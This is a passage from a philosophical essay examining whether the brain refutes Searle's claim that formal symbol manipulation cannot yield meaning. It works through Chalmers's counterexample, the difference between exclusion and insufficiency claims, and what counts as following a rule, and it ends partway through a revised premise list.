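# Does the Brain Disprove the Claim That Rule-Following Systems Cannot Have Meaning?

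## Searle's claim that manipulating symbols does not produce meaning

The Chinese room is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in 1980 to show that running a computer program is not enough to understand a language. It reflects a more general claim, which Searle came to treat as central, that manipulating symbols by formal rules does not by itself produce meaning. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over this claim ever since. One objection is that the brain also seems to work by rules, namely the laws of physics, and yet people mean things by their words and have thoughts about the world. The philosopher David Chalmers (1992) put the objection in that form in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*. Whether the objection succeeds depends on exactly what Searle claimed.

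### Strong AI and the Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) aimed the thought experiment at "strong AI", his name for the view that a computer with the right program is a mind. On this view, the computer literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them too. Searle did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

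Adherents of strong AI hold that a computer running the right program must have thoughts, not just that it might, because they think running the right program is all there is to having thoughts. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a BBC radio lecture, Searle (1984) pointed out that the material therefore makes no difference on this view. A computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have a mind in the same sense as a person, so long as it had the right program with the right inputs and outputs.

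Searle wrote his 1980 paper in response to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader will say he didn't, and Schank's program could give the same sort of answer by using stored information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI took this to show that the machine understood the story.

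Searle tested the idea by imagining himself doing the machine's work. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rulebook tells him which characters to hand back in response to others, identifying them only by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters. Without his knowing it, these are questions about a story, and the characters he hands back are the answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so quickly, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

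The man also answers questions in English, his native language, and to an outsider his answers in both languages look equally good. He understands the English words, but he answers the Chinese questions only by manipulating symbols according to rules, as a computer does. Searle concludes that if running the program doesn't make the man understand Chinese, it doesn't make a computer understand it either, because the computer gets nothing from the program that the man lacks.

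The most common objection, the "systems reply," is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorize everything and do all the steps in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Many critics remained unconvinced because, according to Chalmers, they thought Searle had confused two systems that share a location.

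The story can't settle much on that point, since the two sides disagree about what it describes. In the 1984 lecture, Searle answered the systems reply differently, arguing that the whole system has no more means than the man has of getting from syntax to semantics. This answer doesn't require deciding who or what is in the room, but the argument now depends on a general principle about syntax and semantics instead of on the story.

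### The argument from syntax

Searle made the principle a premise in a short argument, which he gave in the lecture and again in January 1990, in an article for *Scientific American*. The wording varies a little between the two. In substance it runs:

1. Syntax alone defines a computer program.
2. Minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore, running a program is never by itself sufficient for having a mind.

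In this debate, syntax means the properties of a system's elements that formal rules depend on, such as shape or position, regardless of what the elements mean. Semantics is what the elements or states of a system mean or are about. For example, a child who has never learned to count could follow the rule "when you see the marks 2 + 2, write the mark 4" just by recognizing their shapes. Her answer would be correct, but she would have no idea that it was about numbers. Searle says the same of a computer, which types out "4" without any idea that "4" means four, or that it means anything.

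Logicians routinely separate the rules for manipulating symbols from what the symbols mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes how they first define a set of symbols and rules for turning strings of symbols into new strings. They assign the symbols a meaning only afterwards, and they need further proofs to show that the rules never lead from a true string to a false one.

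For Searle, a program is defined by its syntax alone, and this is part of what the word "program" means. He illustrates this in his 1990 article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* with the kind of rule found in mathematician Alan Turing's early theory of computers: print a 0 on the tape, move one square to the left, erase a 1. Anyone who writes such a rule has to specify the marks and the operations, but not what a 0 stands for or what the tape is made of. The same program can therefore run on many kinds of hardware, and programmers can let the symbols stand for whatever they like.

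Searle means the premise about minds as a reminder of something obvious. When someone thinks about Kansas City or wishes for a cold beer, two of his lecture's examples, the thought is about something. Philosophers call this feature of mental states "intentionality", and the 1980 paper mostly uses that term where the later versions use "semantics". The thought may also have a syntax, because words may run through the person's mind, but Searle's point is that it has more than a syntax.

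Most of the controversy concerns the remaining premise, and much depends on the word "sufficient". One property is sufficient for another if anything with the first must also have the second, as being a square is sufficient for having four sides. So Searle's premise, the insufficiency claim, is that no system has content merely because of its syntax. This is weaker than it may look, because it allows a system to have both syntax and meaning if the meaning has some further source. A sentence in the mind of an English speaker, for example, has both.

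Given the insufficiency claim, running a program cannot be sufficient for having a mind. If running some program were sufficient, anything that ran it would have semantic contents, because minds have them. But a program determines only syntax, so syntax would be enough to guarantee semantic contents, which contradicts the insufficiency claim.

Searle's reasons for the insufficiency claim are somewhat in tension. In the lecture he calls it a conceptual truth. In the article he says the Chinese room demonstrated it, then adds that at one level it is true by definition. If the claim rests on the Chinese room, anyone who accepts the systems reply has a reason to doubt it. If it rests on definitions, the systems reply does not affect it, but definitions may establish only that syntax and semantics are different notions, which could still turn out to describe the same thing.

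The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland pressed this last worry in a companion piece in the same issue of the magazine. They complained that Searle was begging the question by assuming that semantics might not turn out to consist of syntax. Someone who shakes a bar magnet in a dark room and sees no light would be wrong to conclude that light cannot be electromagnetic, and someone who shuffles symbols and finds no meaning in them may be making the same mistake. Searle replied that light is different because physicists could explain it by the causal properties of electromagnetic radiation, whereas symbols, considered purely as symbols, have no physical properties to investigate.

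Searle also gave an argument that does not depend on the man's ignorance of Chinese. Suppose the man decides to treat the symbols as moves in a game of chess, and a woman looking in through the window decides that they are predictions about the stock market. The symbols' shapes and the rules for handling them fit each reading equally well. Searle infers that the symbols have no meaning of their own and get one only from an interpreter.

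This seems a better reason than the story alone, since it identifies what the syntax leaves open. But it is less developed than Searle admits. He asserts that the number of possible readings is unlimited, but he does not show how anyone could read an entire rulebook rich enough for conversation in Chinese as a rulebook for chess. Perhaps someone could, but the more intricate the rules are, the less obvious it is that an arbitrary reading will fit them.

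### Which kind of meaning

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of meaning, or content. Suppose a man looks at the mug on his desk each morning and thinks, "That mug is mine." One night a colleague takes it and leaves an exact duplicate. The next morning the man looks at the desk and has the same thought, as far as anything inside him goes, but it is now about a different mug, and it is false.

The meaning that changed overnight is external content, which depends on a system's relations to its surroundings or on its history. The man's sense that a familiar mug of his own is in front of him stayed the same, and this is internal content. Internal content depends only on what the system is like inside. Philosophers also call external content "wide" and internal content "narrow".

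Searle is talking about internal content. Chalmers quotes a passage from 1980 in which Searle imagines that he is a brain in a vat, cut off from the ordinary world. Searle wrote that he could still have exactly the mental states he has now, although most would be false or otherwise unsatisfied. So in at least one important sense of "content", content depends on the operation of the brain and not on the impact of the outside world.

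If Searle had meant external content, his opponents could have answered him easily. They could grant that symbols in a closed room mean nothing, then propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms. If the sight of a hamburger regularly produced one particular symbol, that symbol might come to mean "hamburger" because of what causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a photograph of Turing, which is a photograph of him even if everyone who looks at it thinks it shows somebody else.

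Searle calls this proposal the "robot reply" and rejects it. He imagines the man and his room inside the robot's skull. When the robot picks up a hamburger, a symbol reaches the man, but he doesn't know what caused it, so Searle argues that he cannot know what it means. A believer in external content could fairly object that the symbol may have meaning even if the man doesn't know its cause. But Chalmers points out that if a system cannot have internal content on its own, connecting it to the environment will not supply any, because internal content does not depend on the environment. Many philosophers of Searle's time were turning instead to a thinker's connections with the world to explain meaning, and philosophers dispute whether the brain has any content apart from those connections.

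### The case of the brain

Searle's argument was not meant to show that machines cannot think. He wrote that human beings are machines and that they think, and he left open whether someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. In 1980 he also wrote, "Of course the brain is a digital computer." This concession does little to weaken his argument, because he used "digital computer" for anything that can be described as running a program. He told his radio audience that the pen on his desk, with its very boring program "Stay there," was also a computer by that standard.

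Searle held that the brain runs programs and also has meaning, but that the programs do not produce the meaning. He attributed the meaning to what he called the brain's causal powers, the physical capacities by which brains produce mental states.

Still, Searle's reasons for thinking that the symbols in the room have no meaning seem to apply to the brain too. A nerve cell fires or stays quiet depending on the signals that reach it from other cells. It responds the same way whether or not those signals have anything to do with Kansas City, just as the man with the rulebook follows the same steps whatever the Chinese characters mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil argued in 2002 that Searle's reasoning could also be used to show that human brains understand nothing, since they work by manipulating concentrations of neurotransmitters,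 the chemicals that pass signals between nerve cells, and these are meaningless in themselves. Few people would accept that conclusion, yet the brain does seem to be another system that runs by rules.

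## The argument from the brain, premise by premise

Chalmers used this resemblance between the brain and the Chinese room to defend neural networks, computer models made of many simple units that switch one another on and off. He expected Searle to object that a neural network is still a program, and that syntax is never enough for semantics. So he asked whether a system that runs on syntax could have meaning at any level.

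Before answering, he had to interpret Searle's premise. He took a "syntactic" system to be one that functions by following rules, whether the rules apply to its smallest parts or to larger ones, and he took "semantics" to mean internal content. He then translated the premise "approximately" as the exclusion claim that no system that works entirely by following rules can have internal content. He thought this was false because the brain is such a system and has internal content.

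### The brain as a counterexample

Chalmers did not number his steps, but the argument seems to run like this:

1. Any system whose parts all obey the laws of physics works entirely by following rules.
2. The parts of the brain all obey the laws of physics.
3. Therefore, the brain works entirely by following rules.
4. The brain has internal content.
5. Therefore, at least one system that works entirely by following rules has internal content.
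6. Therefore, the exclusion claim is false.

The argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true too. One brain would be enough to refute the exclusion claim, because the claim covers every rule-following system. Anyone who keeps the exclusion claim has to deny that obeying the laws of physics is a way of following rules, or that the brain obeys them throughout, or that the brain has internal content.

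Chalmers admits that nobody knows all the laws of physics, but he points out that modern science assumes a complete set exists, and his argument needs only that assumption. He also admits that people don't seem to follow rules. A woman may cancel a holiday on a whim, or laugh at a joke she has never heard. But the particles and electrical charges in her brain obey the same laws whatever she does. Whether obeying these laws counts as following rules, in the sense that matters to Searle, is a separate and harder question.

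Chalmers adds that neurons respond only to "content-free properties" of their signals. The argument needs this as well as the laws of physics, because only rules that ignore meaning are syntactic. A librarian who shelves all the books about whales together is following a rule, but she has to know what the books are about. If neurons followed rules like hers, the brain would follow rules without being a syntactic system, and the fact that it has meaning would not contradict Searle's view.

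Chalmers supports the premise that the brain has internal content only by saying that the brain surely has it if any system does. That is enough against Searle, who assumes in the abstract of his 1980 paper that it is an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality.

Other philosophers have been less willing to grant the premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that people understand English and brains do not, although people need brains to understand it. Chalmers's argument seems easy to adapt to this objection, because a whole person obeys the laws of physics as much as a brain does, so he could have used the person as his example.

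### Leibniz's mill and Dennett's syntactic engine

The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) drew the opposite conclusion from much the same observation. In his *Monadology*, he imagines a machine that can think and feel, enlarged until a visitor can walk inside it, as into a mill. The visitor finds parts pushing against one another, but nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, something without parts, and not to a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this passage among the antecedents of the Chinese room.

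The exclusion claim cannot be true if the brain works entirely by rules and has internal content. Chalmers therefore gives it up. Leibniz keeps something very like it and infers that whatever does the thinking is not a mechanism. Either choice is logically consistent, so the question is which statement is most doubtful. Searle could not have followed Leibniz, because he thought that brains are machines that produce thoughts.

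The mill is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because a visitor might not recognize a thought even if it were happening around her. The encyclopedia describes a 1984 thought experiment in which the philosopher David Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it hard to believe that their exchanges of chemicals produce someone who understands English, even though Cole does understand it.

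Chalmers calls it a mystery how the brain understands anything. He grants that if we didn't already know that it does, we would think it implausible that a mechanical system like the brain could. But if our failure to see how meaning arises in the brain doesn't show that the brain lacks it, the same failure with a computer doesn't show much either.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett also regarded the brain as a mechanism that responds only to form, and in 1981 he called it a "syntactic engine". But he would not have accepted Chalmers's argument as it stands. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) denied that anything has intrinsic intentionality, which is meaning that a thing does not get from anything else. Elsewhere, he mocked belief in it as the doctrine that people are "Unmeant Meaners", a play on Aristotle's description of God as the Unmoved Mover.

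Dennett held that all meaning is derived, and that the right program running on a fast enough machine is sufficient for it. He therefore rejected the insufficiency claim outright. But if no system has the kind of content Searle was talking about, then no rule-following system has it, and the exclusion claim is trivially true. Chalmers needs at least one system that really has that content.

Dennett also asked how Searle could know that brains in general produce genuine meaning. Searle called this an obvious empirical fact, but he denied that intelligent behavior was enough to establish it in another creature. Dennett suggested that perhaps the brains of left-handed people only imitate the brains that produce genuine meaning. This is a fair challenge to Searle, but it doesn't weaken Chalmers's argument, which requires only one brain that produces meaning. A reader who is sure that her own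 thoughts have meaning can use her own brain as the example.

### What Searle denied

Searle could have agreed with Chalmers, because he had rejected the exclusion claim himself in 1980. Near the end of his paper from that year, he considers whether a digital computer could think. He replies that, in his broad sense of "digital computer", of course it could, since "we are the instantiations of any number of computer programs, and we can think." An instantiation of a program is a physical thing that runs it.

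But Searle thought the right question was instead whether something could think "solely in virtue of being a computer with the right sort of program", and he answered that it could not.

The man in the Chinese room, for example, runs a program and has plenty of meaningful thoughts, but they do not come from the program. Searle put him there to show that giving a program to something that already has intentionality adds nothing to what it understands.

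The exclusion claim and the insufficiency claim are therefore different, and the difference is easier to see when they are written out. Let *Rx* mean that *x* works entirely by following rules, and let *Cx* mean that *x* has internal content. The exclusion claim is:

∀*x* (*Rx* → ¬*Cx*)

In words: for every *x*, if *x* is rule-governed, *x* lacks content. The insufficiency claim is about syntactic properties, such as running a particular program. If *S* stands for any property of that kind, the claim is:

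¬∃*S* □∀*x* (*Sx* → *Cx*)

In words, no syntactic property guarantees content. The box means "necessarily", which is needed because a guarantee has to cover every system that could have the property, not just the ones that exist.

A brain that follows rules and has meaning refutes the exclusion claim, but it is compatible with the insufficiency claim, because the meaning may come from something other than the rules. Similarly, a single police officer in uniform refutes the claim that nobody in a police uniform is a police officer. But she is no evidence against the claim that wearing the uniform isn't enough to make someone an officer, because she became one in some other way.

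The insufficiency claim has to cover every syntactic property to challenge a view that anyone holds. Nobody thinks that following just any rules is enough for meaning, since a thermostat would then have it. Supporters of strong AI think that some particular program, no doubt a very complicated one, would be enough. Examples therefore give little support to either side, whether Searle cites rule-following systems that lack meaning or his opponents cite one that has it.

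The philosopher Jerry Fodor was one of the main developers of the view that thinking is a kind of computation, and he wrote one of the 27 commentaries published with Searle's 1980 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough by itself for having beliefs. He thought that a system also needed the right causal connections to the world. So Fodor could consistently hold that the brain runs programs and has beliefs, and that running those programs is not sufficient for having beliefs.

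Chalmers's paraphrase is understandable, though, because Searle's position is easy to state in a way that suggests it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports his verdict that a computer's states, "being purely syntactic, lack semantics". This sounds like the exclusion claim, but "purely" is ambiguous. It may mean that every step the system takes follows a rule. In that sense the brain is purely syntactic too, if Chalmers is right about its neurons. Or it may mean that the system has nothing besides its syntax that could give it meaning. In that sense the insufficiency claim does imply that a purely syntactic system lacks meaning, but Searle would deny that the brain is such a system.

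The word "entirely" in the exclusion claim is ambiguous in the same way, and Chalmers seems to switch from one meaning to the other. He argues that the brain is syntactic and has content, then looks for a difference between brains and sentences that would explain why syntax is sufficient for semantics in brains but not in sentences. But his argument shows at most that brains have both syntax and semantics, not that their syntax is sufficient for their semantics.

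### What would make the brain count against the insufficiency claim

Chalmers would need two further premises to close this gap. He does not state them, but an argument that used them might go like this:

1. The total physical state of a brain guarantees its internal content.
2. The total physical state of a brain is a syntactic property.
3. Therefore, some syntactic property guarantees internal content.
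4. Therefore, the insufficiency claim is false.

This argument is also valid. Its first premise means that an exact physical duplicate of a thinking brain would have the same internal content as the original. For Chalmers, this follows almost directly from the definition of internal content. Searle accepts it too. In 1980 he wrote that anyone who could exactly duplicate the causes of thought could duplicate the effects.

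Leibniz would have rejected the premise, since he thought that no arrangement of physical parts was enough for perception. Some philosophers who explain meaning by a system's history or surroundings would also reject it if it were about mental content in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of Swampman, a creature that lightning creates in a swamp and that happens to match a human being molecule for molecule. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, Swampman would only appear to have mental states, because real ones require the right history. But Dretske was not talking about internal content, and someone who agreed with him could accept the premise as it stands while doubting that internal content exists.

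Searle disputed the premise that the brain's physical state is syntactic. He wrote that what matters about the brain is the actual properties of its sequence of synapses, not the "formal shadow" cast by that sequence. A large enough set of water pipes could reproduce the pattern in which a Chinese speaker's neurons fire, but not the neurons' chemistry. Searle thought the chemistry might be what produces meaning, or at least that the pattern alone would not.

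Nothing in Chalmers's description of the brain rules this out. He says that the brain is a syntactic device "at some level", but something that is syntactic at some level can have other properties too. A printed sentence has a syntax, and it also has a color and a certain amount of ink. The meaning of a signal doesn't affect how a neuron responds to it, but it doesn't follow that everything about the neuron is a matter of form.

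Chalmers could rely on the weaker premise that the formal part of the brain's physical state is enough to determine the state's content, even if the state has other parts. This is roughly what functionalists believe. They define a mental state by its role in causing other states and behavior, not by what it is made of.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued for something like this in his 1980 commentary. He imagined surgeons replacing the cells of a person's brain with chips that take in and send out the same signals. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, the person would probably keep talking just as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn intended this as an objection to Searle. The result seems strange but is not a contradiction, and Searle had never taken fluent speech as proof of meaning.

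Pylyshyn needed the chips because an ordinary brain has both the pattern of firing and the chemistry, so by itself it cannot show which of the two is responsible for meaning. To separate them, a philosopher has to imagine a system that has the pattern without the chemistry. People disagree about whether such a system would mean anything, and the brain was supposed to settle that disagreement.

Some philosophers nevertheless count what matters about the brain as syntax. Shaffer (2009) argues in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* that what matters about syntax is just structure, that structure is as real as anything else, and that Searle has no argument that structure could not produce meaning. The computer scientist William Rapaport goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that understanding is itself a special kind of syntactic structure, which links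 symbols such as Chinese words to concepts that are also syntactic structures.

Jason Ford complained that Rapaport and Searle used "syntax" and "semantics" in different senses and so were arguing about different things. Rapaport replied in *Yes, She Was!* (2010) that Ford had misunderstood him. Whoever was right, shifting between senses is a real danger here. If "syntax" covers every physical property of the brain, the brain's physical state is syntactic by definition, and anyone who accepts that this state guarantees its content must agree that syntax can be sufficient for semantics. But Searle never denied that the brain's physical properties are sufficient for meaning; he denied only that formal properties, which water pipes could share, are sufficient.

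### Whether the Chinese room supports the insufficiency claim

Even if the brain does not disprove the insufficiency claim, Searle still has to give a reason to believe it, and two critics have argued that the Chinese room does not provide one.

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland objects that Searle argues from a fact about the man to a conclusion about the system that includes him. This is like inferring that a company has never exported pajamas from the fact that its cleaner never has. Copeland argues only that the conclusion does not follow, whether or not it is true. He does not say that the system understands Chinese, and he agrees with Searle that simply asserting this would beg the question.

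Searle replied that the man could memorize the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside him. This reply relies on a different principle, which Copeland states roughly as the claim that if a person cannot do something, no part of him can do it either. To refute this, Copeland imagines that scientists kidnap a man and install a theorem-proving program in a small area of his brain. The man watches the proofs appear on a screen and can't make sense of any of them, though a part of him is producing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another example from a later paper by Copeland, in which parts of our brains solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most of us could not solve them ourselves.

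The brain is more useful against the inference that the room doesn't understand because the man in it doesn't than it was against the insufficiency claim itself. The Churchlands pointed out that none of their neurons understands English, although the whole brain does. Searle could not consistently object, because, as Copeland notes, he saw nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English. So he had to accept that a system can understand a language when none of its working parts do, which weakens that inference.

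Shaffer focuses on the step from the story to the general principle. He argues that Searle cannot treat the insufficiency claim as a logical truth, since it is what his opponents dispute, so he has to derive it from the story. But the story could establish at most that the man lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker. To reach the general principle, Searle must also assume that if the man lacks those states, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer thinks this assumption is probably false.

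To show how it could be false, Shaffer describes a possible world that is like ours except for one law of nature, which makes meaning emerge from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. In that world, the man might fail to understand Chinese because his rules were not rich enough, and richer rules would have made him understand it. Shaffer sees no contradiction in this, because liquidity is also an emergent property and nobody finds it impossible.

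Searle meant the story to cover richer rules too. He wrote that whatever formal principles go into the computer, a human could follow them without understanding anything. But if Shaffer's world is possible, that claim is not true in every possible world, and Searle would need a reason besides the story to think it is true in ours.

Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misread the modal scope of one of Searle's main premises (how much of the premise the possibility or necessity applies to). According to Nute, Searle's argument does not contain the error Shaffer attributed to it.

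Part of the difficulty is that "sufficient" can mean two things. Being a square is logically sufficient for having four sides, whatever the laws of nature are. Dropping a wine glass onto a stone floor may be causally sufficient for breaking it, but only because of the laws of nature. Under different laws, it might bounce. In Shaffer's world, rich syntax is causally but not logically sufficient for meaning, because without the extra law the same syntax would produce no meaning. So Searle can still call the insufficiency claim a conceptual truth, provided he means that syntax is never logically sufficient for semantics.

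This version of the claim rules out less than Searle wanted. It counts against the view that running the right program is all there is to having a mind, which is how he defined strong AI, but not against the view that, given the laws of nature, running the right program would cause a computer to understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon and Eisenstadt made a similar distinction in 2002. They accepted that Searle had refuted the thesis that a program able to pass for human would necessarily understand, but thought he had left open the empirical thesis that someone could program a computer to meet our ordinary standards for understanding.

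Searle's claim about the brain is also causal. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Searle describes the brain's operation as "causally sufficient for intentionality". An argument from the brain could therefore show, at best, that some syntactic property is causally sufficient for meaning. That would still be a serious result, because our world would then resemble the one Shaffer imagined. Shaffer mentions in a footnote that the two may be the same. But the result depends on the brain's meaning coming from its structure, regardless of what the structure is made of, and Searle thought it came from the biology.

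## Whether obeying the laws of physics counts as following rules

Chalmers calls the laws of physics "iron-clad rules", and his counterexample depends on taking the phrase literally. People say that a driver obeys the speed limit and that a falling stone obeys the law of gravity, but only the driver knows about the rule and could ignore it. If the exclusion claim is about the driver's kind of rule-following, a brain that merely obeys physics is not a counterexample to it.

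### Being described by a rule and being guided by one

In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished "rules of conduct", which a person can be conscious of and act on, from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature as they apply to a human body. His example of a law of behaviour was that if you pinch a man, he will squeak. Turing was replying to an argument that people cannot be machines, because machines run by definite rules and nobody could write down rules for what a person should do in every situation. For example, a driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones may find that a fault has lit both at once. Turing agreed that there is no complete set of such rules, but he classed them as rules of conduct, not laws of behaviour.

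Turing associated being a machine with having laws of behavior, not rules of conduct, so people could lack a complete set of rules and still be machines. Failing to find the laws doesn't prove much either. Turing had put a small program on a computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its answer to a new number by studying its earlier answers.

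Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished between "fitting" and "guiding". A rule fits someone's behavior if it describes the behavior correctly. It guides the behavior only if it helps to cause it, and for Quine this requires that the person know the rule and be able to state it. He imagined two schools in Denmark that teach boys English from different grammar books. The rules differ but allow exactly the same sentences, so both sets fit what every boy says, but each set guides only the boys who learned it. Neither guides native English speakers. According to Quine, falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies only in the sense that it fits them.

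The linguist Noam Chomsky believed in something between fitting a rule and being guided by one. He thought native speakers have rules of grammar implicitly in mind, though they cannot state them. Quine asked what evidence could show that a speaker was using one set of unstated rules rather than another that allowed the same sentences. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King says the general view is that Chomsky answered Quine, but King disagrees.

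The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1954 that learning a language cannot depend entirely on obeying rules. If learning a language means learning to obey its rules, and obeying a rule means using the language it is stated in, then a child would need a second language before she could learn her first, and a third before she could learn the second. She can avoid this regress if she merely conforms to the rules, because people can conform to a rule they have never thought of. But Sellars thought mere conformity was not enough, since it might be an accident. He described a middle case, such as a bee's dance, in which behavior happens because of the pattern it belongs to, although the creature doesn't intend the pattern.

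Searle's account of rule-following is close to Quine's idea of guiding, but he adds that the meaning of the rule must do some of the causing. In another of his radio lectures, *Grandmother Knew Best* (1984), he argued that the meaning of a rule guides a person who follows it, whereas a computer only manipulates symbols. Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, illustrated the point with driving in Britain, where he follows the rule "drive on the left." British cars have the steering wheel on the right, so he would drive in just the same way if his rule were to keep the wheel nearest the center line. But that isn't the rule he follows. If he took an American car to Britain, the two rules would send him to opposite sides of the road. (The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a harder problem, about what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another.)

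For Searle, a rule also sets a standard that a person can fail to meet. If the rule is to drive on the left, a driver who strays onto the right has made a mistake, and the rule still stands. A falling stone cannot make such a mistake, because if it fell at a speed that contradicted a law of physics, physicists would have to correct the law.

For Searle, a person follows a rule only if they can become conscious of it, have the concepts that appear in it, and are free to break it. His dog Ludwig can catch a tennis ball that has bounced off a wall. A cognitive scientist might credit Ludwig with an unconscious rule about angles of reflection, the elasticity of the ball and air friction. Searle objects that Ludwig isn't following such a rule, because he has none of these concepts and could never become aware of it.

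### If following a rule requires understanding it

If Searle is right that nothing follows a rule unless it understands the rule and acts on it, then the brain, as physics describes it, follows no rules. A neuron doesn't know the laws of electricity and couldn't decide to break them. A person may follow plenty of rules, such as recipes and the rules of tennis, but these don't account for everything her brain does. On this view, Chalmers's first premise, that any system whose parts obey the laws of physics works entirely by following rules, is false, and the counterexample fails.

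This doesn't rescue the exclusion claim, because a computer chip doesn't understand its program either. Searle himself insists on this in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, where he compares a person who does a calculation by hand with a machine that does the same one. The person consciously follows the steps, which explains why she gets the answer. The machine "is not literally following any rules at all", though its designers have made it behave as if it were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that the man in the Chinese room follows instructions, while a computer "follows" its program only "in some sense".

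So the man in the room follows rules, and the chip that he is supposed to represent does not. And the man has internal content. His rulebook is in English, and he couldn't use it if he didn't understand it. The same is true of anything else that follows rules in this sense, because understanding a rule is already a state with content. If *Rx* again means that *x* works entirely by following rules, and *Cx* that *x* has internal content, the definition guarantees that:

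∀*x* (*Rx* → *Cx*)

The exclusion claim says that anything with *R* lacks *C*. Any system with *R* would therefore refute it, and no one would need to examine a brain. The claim is false by definition unless nothing works entirely by following rules.

Perhaps no system works only by following rules it understands. The man understands his rulebook because he understands English. If understanding English also meant following rules that he understood, he would need another rulebook for that, and Sellars's regress would begin. At some point he must simply respond to the words. If the same is true of every rule-follower, the exclusion claim is only vacuously true, because there are no systems for it to apply to, and we could conclude nothing about computers from it.

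Searle's argument is little affected either way, because a person can understand a set of rules without understanding what they are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Turing's "paper machine", a chess program he wrote in ordinary language for a person to carry out by hand. The operator must understand the instructions but need not know how to play chess, or even that he is playing it. Similarly, the man in Searle's room is a counterexample to the exclusion claim because he understands his English rulebook, but he still does not understand Chinese.

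### If following a rule means behaving lawfully

Chalmers clearly means something weaker, since he doesn't suggest that neurons understand physics. If following a rule only means behaving as some law describes, his premise is true and the brain follows rules. A chip does too, because its transistors pass or block current depending on the voltage that reaches them, and they can't choose to do otherwise any more than neurons can.

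A defender of Searle might object that a computer stores its program in memory, whereas a brain contains no copy of the laws of physics. This seems to be a real difference. Changing the stored program changes how the machine behaves, so the program looks like a cause of that behavior and not just a description of it. Searle discusses such a case in his address. When he presses a key on his computer, the result depends on which of two text editors is running, and it seems natural to explain the result by naming the program.

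Searle replies that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware that runs it. He thinks the explanation works because it refers indirectly to the people who programmed the machine. That is doubtful, since the circuits would respond in the same way if the program had got into the memory by accident. But he is right about the causal powers. A stored instruction is a pattern of voltages, and the circuits respond to it according to physical laws that are not stored in the machine. If they had to look up a rule for reading each instruction, they would need another rule for reading that rule. So the chip, like a neuron, obeys laws without looking them up.

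The trouble with this weak sense of rule-following is that everything obeys the laws of physics. Searle gives the example of a stone that falls off a cliff. Ignoring the air, the distance *S* that it falls in time *t* is:

*S* = ½*gt*²

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 meters per second squared, so the stone falls 4.9 meters in the first second and 19.6 meters in the first two. Someone could describe the stone as solving this equation as it falls. But if that makes it a rule-following system, then every physical thing is one, and the exclusion claim becomes the claim that no physical thing has internal content. Chalmers's example of the brain refutes that claim if the brain has content. But Leibniz might have made that claim, not Searle, and it gives no reason to be more suspicious of computers than of anything else.

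Obeying the laws of physics cannot be what makes a computer run its program, either, because a computer obeys them whether or not it follows the program. If a chip overheats and prints "5" in answer to 2 + 2, it has departed from its program, but every electron in it has still obeyed the laws of physics.

### Rules for handling tokens

The debate needs a sense of "following rules" that applies to the chip but not to the stone, and that doesn't require the chip to understand anything. Some cognitive scientists have proposed one. According to Searle, they hold that a computation can describe a system that does not carry it out. The stone's fall fits an equation, but the stone contains no symbols for a computation to work on.

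The stone lacks what Chalmers calls "computational tokens", the smallest elements that a system's rules operate on. On an abacus, the tokens are the beads. The sum depends on which rod each bead is on and whether someone has pushed it up or down, not on its color or weight. A system follows rules in this sense if it has tokens and what happens to them depends only on their formal properties. The man in the Chinese room qualifies because of what he does with the characters, not because he understands English.

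Tokens should not have to stand for anything. The cognitive scientists whom Searle describes thought they did, since they said that a computation must work on representations that carry information. Searle complained that he could not find a satisfactory definition of "representation" or "information" in their work. A more direct problem is that if a token had to have a meaning of its own inside the system, every rule-following system would once again have content by definition. Chalmers avoids this by allowing that a 0 or 1 on the tape of a Turing machine may be a token whether or not it represents anything.

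This is the most useful way to read the exclusion claim, because on this reading it is about computers and might be true. But Chalmers's argument now needs repair. The stone shows that a system can obey the laws of physics without following rules in this sense, so his first two premises have to give way to something like these:

1. Any system that works entirely by operations on formally defined tokens works entirely by following rules.
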